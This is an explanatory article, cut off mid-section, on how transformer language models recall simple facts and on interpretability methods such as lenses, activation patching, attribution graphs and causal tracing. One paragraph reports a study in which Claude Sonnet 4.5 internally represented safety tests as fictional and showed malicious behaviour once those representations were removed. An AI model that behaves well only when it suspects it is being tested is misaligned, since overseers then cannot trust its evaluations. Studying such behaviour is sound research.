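# How a Language Model Answers a Simple Factual Question, and What Its Hidden Computation Shows

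## What does a language model compute before it gives a one-word answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", almost any current model continues with "Paris". It computes the answer through billions of multiplications and additions, using numbers called parameters. Training set the values of these parameters by having the network predict the next word across trillions of words of text. No programmer entered the fact about Paris, and the model doesn't look it up in a database unless it has a search tool.

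Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those operations do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Simple facts are convenient test cases because the right answer is a single word, and replacing France with Italy changes that word predictably.

### From text to vectors

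A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with its ID number in the vocabulary. The model then predicts which token comes next. Mistral, a French AI company, describes language models in its documentation as "Text Completion Machines".

Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word, and adds a marker for the start of the text. Less common names split into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Answers can also be split. In the paper's experiments, the first token of "Washington" could be "Wash", and that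 counted as the answer. A "one-word answer" in this literature therefore often means a one-token answer.

The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. At this stage, the vector for "France" is the same whether the sentence is about capitals or cheese.

### What one layer does

From here on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes the same kind of update:

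**new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output**

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so it doesn't overwrite earlier results. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Information persists unless a later layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that some components do this.

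The *attention output* brings in information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head goes through the same steps:

1. It computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query (measured by their dot product), the more weight that position gets. The weights add up to 1.
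2. It computes a "value" from each of those vectors and takes the weighted average of the values.
3. It multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's residual stream.

Suppose an attention head at "is" puts a weight of 0.9 on "France" and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other words. Almost everything the head adds at "is" then comes from the vector at "France". The matrices that set the weights are separate from those that determine what the head copies, so researchers can study the two independently.

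The *MLP output* (MLP stands for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a simple neural network) depends only on the vector at its own position. The MLP multiplies that vector by a large matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. If x is the old vector and a is the attention output, the MLP output is W₂ · σ(W₁ · (x + a)), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of parameters and σ is the nonlinear function. Llama uses a slightly more elaborate version with three matrices. The formulas also leave out a rescaling of the vectors before each step, which matters for training but not much for understanding how information flows.

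Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "capital" contains nothing about France, because "France" comes later in the sentence. Information about France can reach the vector at "is" only through attention heads, because no other component moves information between positions.

### From the last vector to "Paris"

After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position, "is", to predict what comes next. It multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

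**probability of "Paris" = exp(logit of "Paris") ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary**

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Lyon", "Paris" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the two logits are.

The network's computation ends with this list of probabilities, and a small separate procedure picks the token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. The example commands on Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, set the temperature to 0.5. This doubles every gap between logits, so the factor of 7.4 becomes about 55.

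The model always gives some probability to next words other than "Paris". These include other cities, but also words like "a", which could begin "a city on the Seine". Researchers usually deal with this by choosing which prompts to study. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 (2019) and 1,199 for GPT-J (2021). Their results therefore describe successful recall and may not apply when the model gets the fact wrong.

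### How much arithmetic this takes

Llama 3.1 8B is a useful reference model because its parameters are available to download. Meta released it in July 2024, and it is small by current standards. Researchers still often study it, as in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists its dimensions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a paper on training that used the same architecture, gives the exact vocabulary size.

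| Part of Llama 3.1 8B | Size |
|---|---|
| Layers | 32 |
| Numbers in each residual-stream vector | 4,096 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 |
| Inner width of each MLP | 14,336 |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |

The parameter count follows from these figures:

- The attention matrices in one layer hold about 42 million parameters.
- The three MLP matrices in one layer hold 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 176 million.
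- All the layers together hold 32 × (42 + 176) million ≈ 6.98 billion.
- The embedding and unembedding matrices hold 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 1.05 billion.

That makes 8.03 billion in total, hence the "8B" in the name. About four fifths of the parameters in the layers belong to MLPs.

To get from parameters to operations, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple rule: about two operations per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For a prompt of ten tokens, the layers need 10 × 2 × 6.98 billion ≈ 140 billion operations. The unembedding adds about 1 billion if the model computes it only at the last position, where the answer is due. Matching queries with keys and averaging the values costs extra, but for so short a text only around 2.6 million operations per token, or 0.02% of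 the total. (Multiplying the full 8 billion parameters by 20 gives 160 billion, which is close enough for most purposes. The embedding step is a lookup and costs almost nothing.)

The rule needs an adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many alternative MLPs and send each token through only a few of them. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that such a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token, and that only the parameters in use count towards the amount of computation.

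The figure of 140 billion operations depends on the length of the prompt and the size of the model, not on how hard the question is. Ten tokens of gibberish would take exactly as many. Nor does this amount of computation guarantee a right answer. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, Meta reports 77.6% exact matches for the base version of this model and 91.8% for the model in the same family with 405 billion parameters.

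### Facts as triples, vectors as mixtures

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital of, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the attribute. Hochman and colleagues use the same scheme for prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the attribute is "German". Geva and colleagues treat every token outside the subject as part of the relation, so in the running example the relation covers "The capital of" and "is", on either side of the subject.

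Word order affects what the model can compute at each position. In "The capital of France is", the words "capital of" come before "France", so the vector at "France" can already reflect what the question is about. In "France has as its capital the city of", "France" comes before any mention of the relation, so whatever the model computes at that position has to be useful for questions about the capital, the language, the currency or anything else.

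The usual explanation of how one vector can hold so much information is superposition. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, called a feature, and the vector at "France" is a sum of many features, such as country, European and French language. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. Two directions picked at random overlap by only about 1/√4,096 = 1/64 of their length.

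Small overlaps do add up. If 50 other features of equal strength are active, the interference with any one feature is typically √50/64 ≈ 0.11 of its own strength, which is tolerable. With 4,000 active features, the interference would be about as strong as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if a model uses few of its many features at a time. (Real features are not random directions, so these numbers are only a guide.)

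The evidence for this picture is decent but indirect. Elhage and colleagues argue that far more units write into the stream than it has dimensions, so the units must share space. In the first half of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the MLPs have about 229,000 internal units writing into a stream of 4,096 numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies more recent models, assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. This gives far more directions than dimensions, but the paper finds that only a relatively small number are strongly active at once. Much of the research on factual recall depends on the assumption that every concept corresponds neatly to a direction, but neither result proves it.

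### Forward pass, chain of thought and answer

Everything up to this point happens in one forward pass, a single run of the text through all the model's layers that ends in a prediction for the next token. One pass is enough to produce the answer "Paris".

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this text takes a separate forward pass, after which the system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. The system keeps the keys and values from earlier positions in memory, so with Llama 3.1 8B each further token takes only about 15 billion operations. A 200-token chain of thought takes around 3 trillion operations, about twenty times as many as the original ten-token prompt.

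Writing out intermediate results also changes what the model can compute. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from layer 30 cannot go back to layer 5, and the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into the pass. Once the model has written the result as a token, the next pass takes it in at the bottom and all 32 layers can work on it. How much the extra text helps depends on the task. Meta reports that the chat version of the 8B model scored 73.0% with a chain of thought on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 69.4% without one. But the prompts without a chain of thought included five worked examples and the others included none, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the chain of thought.

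The final answer is the part of the model's output text that responds to the question. The chain of thought is also output text, but some chat products collapse it and show only the answer, so it is easy to mistake for the model's internal computation. A model may complete "The capital of France is" without a chain of thought, but it always runs a forward pass.

People often describe this internal computation as hidden, which can mean that it is not displayed. For a ten-token prompt, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B takes on about 1.35 million numbers, counting the embeddings and the vectors after each layer. The answer is one of 128,256 possible tokens, so it carries at most 17 bits of information and has to leave out nearly all of the computation. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print all 1.35 million numbers, but it is difficult to know what they mean.

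"Hidden" can also mean *concealed*, which implies that something keeps information out of the text that would otherwise appear there. Showing that a model computes things it doesn't print is not enough to establish this. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model printed only the count, while its internal vectors also carried concepts such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". It didn't need to print "halfway" in order to count, so the word's absence is no sign of concealment. The same paper describes a more worrying pattern in safety tests, where the internal vectors sometimes represented the situation as "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show malicious behaviour that it had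 not shown before. Concealment is a more reasonable description there, because the experiment identified something inside the model that had been holding the behaviour back.

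## How can researchers observe the steps between question and answer?

Some methods translate an internal vector into a label or a list of words. Others change the vector and measure what happens to the answer. Translating a vector usually takes less work, but the vector can carry information that the model never uses, so researchers normally also need to change it to support a claim about how the model arrived at "Paris".

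### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To test whether the vector at "France" contains the information that France is in Europe, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on sentences about many countries and save the vector at each country's name, always from the same layer.
2. Label each vector "Europe" or "elsewhere".
3. Fit a direction w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the European countries and negative for the others, where h is the saved vector.
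4. Check the accuracy on countries left out of the fitting.

Only the result of step 4 counts as evidence. Step 3 will almost always succeed, even for random labels, because each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are only about 200 countries.

High accuracy on new countries shows that a simple formula can extract the label, but not that the model extracts it too. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) warns that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance. A probe is also limited to the labels someone thought to give it.

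### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the vector at some intermediate layer, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the model's own output step:

**logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))**

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before W_U. The result is a ranked list of vocabulary words.

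Suppose a tiny model has vectors of three numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 1, 0) for "Paris", (1, −1, 0) for "Lyon" and (0, 0, 1) for "a". If we ignore the rescaling, each word's logit is the dot product of its row with the vector. For the middle layer below, the logit of "Paris" is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 2.5.

| Layer | Vector at "is" | Logits: Paris, Lyon, a | Probabilities: Paris, Lyon, a |
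|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 27%, 27%, 45% |
| Middle | (2, 0.5, 1) | 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 63%, 23%, 14% |
| Final | (2, 2, 0.5) | 4, 0, 0.5 | 95%, 2%, 3% |

The lens ranks "a" first in the early layer and "Paris" first from the middle layer on. The last row is the model's actual prediction, and the other rows show what it would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist saw a similar progression, often from nonsense to words of the right type to the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor" before the model settled on "oregressive".

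The lens works only if intermediate layers use roughly the same coordinates as the final one. Suppose the tiny model stored its middle vector with the first and third numbers swapped, as (1, 0.5, 2), and a later layer swapped them back. The model would lose no information, but the lens would rank "a" first, with a logit of 2 against 1.5 for "Paris". *interpreting GPT* suggests why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the same coordinates is easy to learn, and a training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

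The lens works less well on other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They also found that the lens is systematically biased towards some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

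### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues therefore add a correction before the output step:

**tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A · h + b)**

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the first and third numbers would fully correct the reading. For a real model, the researchers don't know the right correction, so they train A and b to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

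This makes it a good tool for finding out how early the output becomes predictable, but a worse one for finding the intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. On a question with the unstated middle step "Mars" and the answer "red", its top word was "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. "Mars" appeared in some layers, but ranked lower.

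According to the paper, early vectors already contain clues to what kind of word will come next, and training rewards the lens for turning those clues into a guess. In roughly the first third of the layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant b, which is the same for every input. The better score at those depths reflects which words are common and depends very little on the prompt.

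Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's own output instead of the correct answer, so that training wouldn't reward it for learning facts missing from the model. The lens could still reach the model's answer in fewer steps than the model takes.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also inserts a matrix before the output step. The difference is where the matrix comes from. The researchers calculate it from the effects that small changes in the vector have on the rest of the model:

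1. They run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
2. For a vector at layer ℓ and position t, they calculate how a small change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final-layer vector, both at t and at every later position t′. This table of slopes is called a Jacobian.
3. They average the tables over all positions and texts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer.
4. To read a vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own output step.

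**J_ℓ = average, over texts, t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)**

**Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))**

If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Because the lens includes later positions, it can pick up a concept that the model may put into words later, even if that concept doesn't affect the next word.

Averaging the Jacobian over contexts separates a vector's general effect on what the model is likely to say from its effect in one context. Suppose that strengthening the "France" direction raises the logit of "France" by 1 in each of four contexts. In one of them, a question about capitals, it also raises the logit of "Paris" by 2, but it has no effect on "Paris" in the other three. The Jacobian from the capital question alone would rank "Paris" first, while the average ranks "France" first, with 1 for "France" and 0.5 for "Paris", which better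 describes what the vector represents.

The paper calls each vocabulary word's direction at a given layer a J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which also applies the lens to vision models, points out that a small push along a word's J-lens vector raises that word's average score faster than an equally small push in any other direction. This is because the average of several slopes is the slope of the average. The property is exact but holds only for small pushes, and on any single prompt some other direction may work better.

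The evidence that the Jacobian lens works is fairly good. The researchers assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the lens recovered more of these concepts than the logit or tuned lens did on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions, but removing its directions from the model disrupted the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, which its developers consider an advantage.

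The lens's developers ran those tests, which include only concepts with one-token names. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides some outside confirmation. It tried both lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22–24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This result comes from a single prompt, but anyone can repeat the test.

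The lens has several other limits:

- A concept without a one-token name shows up in pieces, if at all. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection".
- The output is a list, so it doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another.
- Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The developers don't know whether the fault lies with the lens or there is nothing there to read.
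- Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense to a human.

Researchers can also use the J-lens vectors to edit the model. To swap "France" for "China", they measure how much of each direction the current vector contains, say 3 and 0.5. They exchange the two amounts, leave the rest of the vector unchanged, and let the model continue. If the answer changes from Paris to Beijing, the model was using that representation.

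### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from a different run. It requires two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted prompt). The procedure is:

1. Run the clean prompt and save all of its internal vectors.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and position overwrite the vector with the saved clean one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
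4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the clean answer.

A convenient measure is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery score puts it on a scale where 0 means that the patch had no effect and 1 means that it restored the clean result:

**recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)**

If the difference is +6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +3.5 after the patch, the recovery is (3.5 + 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.75.

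Researchers can work out some scores from the architecture alone. Patching the vector at "capital" always gives 0, because that word comes before the country. Patching the country's position before the first layer gives 1, because it turns the prompt back into the clean one. Patching "is" after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector. Researchers run experiments to find the layers at which the score falls at the country's position and rises at "is". For this six-token prompt, testing every position after each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers takes 6 × 32 = 192 patched runs. A shortcut called attribution patching uses slopes to estimate the effects without running each patch.

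A recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that the vector contains 75% of the fact, because the scores of separate components don't have to add up to 1. If two components each carry enough information to produce "Paris", patching either one gives a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2. If the answer requires both, each may score 0 on its own. The opposite experiment, patching corrupted vectors into the clean run, helps to tell these cases apart, because corrupting a single component breaks the answer only when both are required.

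The choice of prompts also limits what researchers can find by patching. France and Italy are both European countries, and both prompts are about capitals, so comparing them can't reveal where the model represents "Europe" or "capital of". Comparing the France prompt with "The currency of France is" would help show where the model represents the relation.

### Attention knockout and ablation

Attention knockout tests where information travels. Researchers block the route from "France" to "is" by setting the matching score between these positions to minus infinity before the model turns the scores into weights. The weight on "France" then becomes exactly 0. In their study of factual recall, Geva and colleagues block the route in several neighbouring layers at a time, because information blocked in only one layer can still cross in the next.

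If the model then fails to produce "Paris", something necessary for that answer was passing between those positions in those layers, though the experiment doesn't identify what. The experiment also increases the head's remaining weights, because they must still add up to 1. If the head had put 0.9 of its weight on "France", removing that weight makes the weights on all the other words ten times as large, and the head adds a lot of material that it normally wouldn't.

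Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, or removes a single direction from the residual stream. Removing a direction v of length 1 from a vector h gives h − (h · v)v. In the toy model, removing the direction (0, 1, 0) turns the middle vector (2, 0.5, 1) into (2, 0, 1). "Paris" and "Lyon" then both have a logit of 2, so only this direction separated the capital from the other city.

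A researcher who removes a whole component has to choose what replaces its output. Using zero can cause damage that has nothing to do with France, because a head may add roughly the same vector to every text, and later layers may depend on that constant. Belrose and colleagues make this objection to the logit lens, which in effect sets the output of every remaining layer to zero. Using the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another prompt, avoids this problem. For directions, a sensible control is to remove random ones of the same size and check that this hurts the model's performance less than removing the direction under study.

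### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines reading and intervention in a diagram of one particular answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The individual units inside an MLP usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers first built a replacement model that is easier to interpret:

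1. They trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. They then labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them.
2. For the prompt under study, they copied the attention weights from the original model and held them fixed.
3. They added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the features leave unexplained.
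4. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered each later one, and removed the weak connections.
5. They grouped related features by hand and drew the result.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it's only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or activated groups of features in Claude itself. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph predicted that suppressing "Dallas" features would weaken "Texas" features but not "say a capital" features, and this is roughly what happened.

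The intervention method guarantees some of this agreement because it holds the earlier layers at preset values, which forces certain effects there to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify, and the standard is subjective. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs also leave part of factual recall unexplained, because the method copies the attention weights. A graph can show what a head moved from "France" to "is" but not why the head attended to "France".

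### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method gives its results in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one internal vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt vector resemble the original:

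**score = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)**

The autoencoders in the paper score 0.6–0.8, where always outputting the average vector would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries that another Claude model wrote, though this may introduce biases. To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, they paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

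The main danger is that the verbalizer, which is a full language model, can add claims that sound plausible but are false. For example, it wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such errors were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

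These checks cover only claims about the input text, because anyone can compare those claims with the text. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model has already worked out the answer" this way. The method is probably best used to generate hypotheses for other methods to test. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had calculated a sum before a rigged tool returned the wrong answer, and an attribution graph supported this.

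Researchers can also edit a description, rebuild the vector from it and steer the model with the difference between the old and new vectors. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, they succeeded only about half the time. The amount of computation required also limits the method. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and training on the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

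### Unused concepts, unnatural states and backup components

A concept can be readable without affecting how the model does the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example using Spanish passages. "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens whether Claude was naming the language or continuing the text. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", Claude named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The representation affected only the first task, so an intervention on one task doesn't show what a representation does in another.

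Interventions can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Even a patch from a real run does this. If researchers replace the vector at "Italy" with the one for "France" at layer 16, the vector at "is" still contains whatever it picked up from "Italy" in earlier layers. The model may handle the mixture sensibly, or its response may have little to do with normal recall. Strong steering makes an abnormal response more likely, and some of the failed "mouse" rhymes ended in phrases like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A patch that produces a specific, predicted answer is much better evidence than one that only stops the model from giving the old answer, since almost any large disturbance can do that.

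Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When researchers remove a component, later ones sometimes compensate, which is known as self-repair or the hydra effect. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 6 logits, of which one head contributes 2 and a backup head 0.5. Removing the main head should reduce the lead to 4. But if the backup head then raises its contribution to 2, the lead falls only to 5.5, and the main head appears to contribute 0.5 logits instead of 2.

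Some of the repair may simply result from rescaling. The model scales the final vector to a standard size, so if an ablation shortens the vector by 10%, what remains grows by about 11%.

One remedy is to hold the later components at their values from the normal run, so that they cannot respond. In the example, this would show the full loss of 2. Removing both heads together would show how much the answer depends on the pair. But freezing components puts the model in an unnatural state. The frozen run measures what the head contributes when the model is intact, while ordinary ablation measures how well the model performs without it. A small effect from ordinary ablation therefore doesn't prove that the head contributed nothing.

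## By what steps does the model get from the name to the answer?

The standard account of factual recall has three steps. The early and middle layers add many facts about France to the vector at "France". The vector at "is" picks up which fact is needed. Attention heads in the upper layers then move that fact from "France" to "is". This account rests mainly on two studies, from 2022 and 2023, of models that are small and old by current standards. Later work has repeated parts of both studies.

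### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal vectors that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the researchers added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model lost most of the information about which building this was. They then restored one vector at a time from the normal run and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

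**indirect effect = P("Seattle") with noise and one vector restored − P("Seattle") with noise**

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector had a large effect in two places: the final position in the last layers, as expected, and the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the effect peaked around layer 15.

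The paper gives two different figures for this peak. The main text reports 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the probability that the noise removed. An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which works out to 6.5 points, or about a third of the loss. Both effects are large for one vector out of several hundred.

The researchers restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the final position, attention had the larger effect, which peaked around layer 32.

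To test what the MLPs do, the researchers also restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The low-layer vectors therefore matter because later MLPs process them. By the higher layers, the vector already contains what the MLPs add. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values produced no such change.

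Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries them to the final position. They found broadly the same pattern in four other models, ranging from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, and with other types of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough to damage the answer. They also tested their conclusion by editing facts in the MLPs.

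These are averages, and some individual facts don't fit them. For "Windows Media Player", the model retrieved the manufacturer at "Windows", not "Player". For "Mitsubishi Electric", the model's answer that the headquarters are in Tokyo didn't depend on "Electric". In other cases the model may have been guessing. Its answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to come mainly from the title "Madame", and its answer that one person played the piano seemed to come mainly from the word "performing" in the prompt.

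The balance between MLPs and attention may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall in models based on Alibaba's Qwen depends more on attention than on MLPs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including Qwen and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which are trained to use context on both sides of a gap. All four had the same two sites. MLPs dominated the early site, though early attention also contributed in Qwen and Dream. Both papers report a larger role for attention in Qwen than in some other models, but their results differ on whether it outweighs the MLPs.

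### The order in which information arrives

Causal tracing shows where important information is, but not when it moves. Geva and colleagues studied its movement with attention knockout. They stopped the final position from attending either to the subject or to all the other words (the relation). They did this within a window of neighbouring layers, 9 in the same 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 in the 28-layer GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model.

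Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. This order makes sense if the vector at the final position has to represent the relation before attention heads can select the right fact.

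The researchers also blocked all of the subject's tokens except one. The probability usually fell little if the remaining token was the last one in the name, but typically fell by 50–100% if it was any other token. This supports the earlier finding that the end of the name matters most.

Some of the measured damage is unrelated to facts, because both models rely heavily on the first position in the text, whatever word is there, and blocking it hurts the answer. When the researchers left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, and the two peaks remained in the same order. But in GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5–20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, so the evidence on how many layers the relation keeps arriving for is weaker than it appears in the main figures.

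### Step one: subject enrichment

To find out what the vector at the end of a name contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 top-ranked words. They then calculated the share of these words that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. They call this share the attributes rate.

For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". At the subject's last token, the attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. The average of the name's embeddings had a rate of only about 4%, so most of these associations come from the layers. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLPs cut the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

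The attributes rate is a loose measure, because a word can appear in an article without being an attribute of its subject. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment seems to add many associations, some of them wrong for the subject.

Hochman and colleagues measured more directly how much enrichment a particular answer requires. They let the model process the name up to some layer, then held the vectors at the name fixed in all later layers. If the model still answered correctly, it needed no further processing at those positions. On 2,000 prompts per model, the earliest layer at which this worked averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

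This is much earlier than the peak of the attributes rate in GPT-2. Apart from the difference in models, one possible explanation is that the logit lens works poorly on early vectors, so the facts are present before it detects them. Another is that the later layers add associations that aren't needed to answer the prompt. Both may be true.

### Step two: relation propagation

The vectors for the relation need much less preparation than those for the subject. When Geva and colleagues replaced vectors at later layers with ones from early layers, the replacement did the most damage at the subject's positions. The vectors at other positions were largely ready after the first layer.

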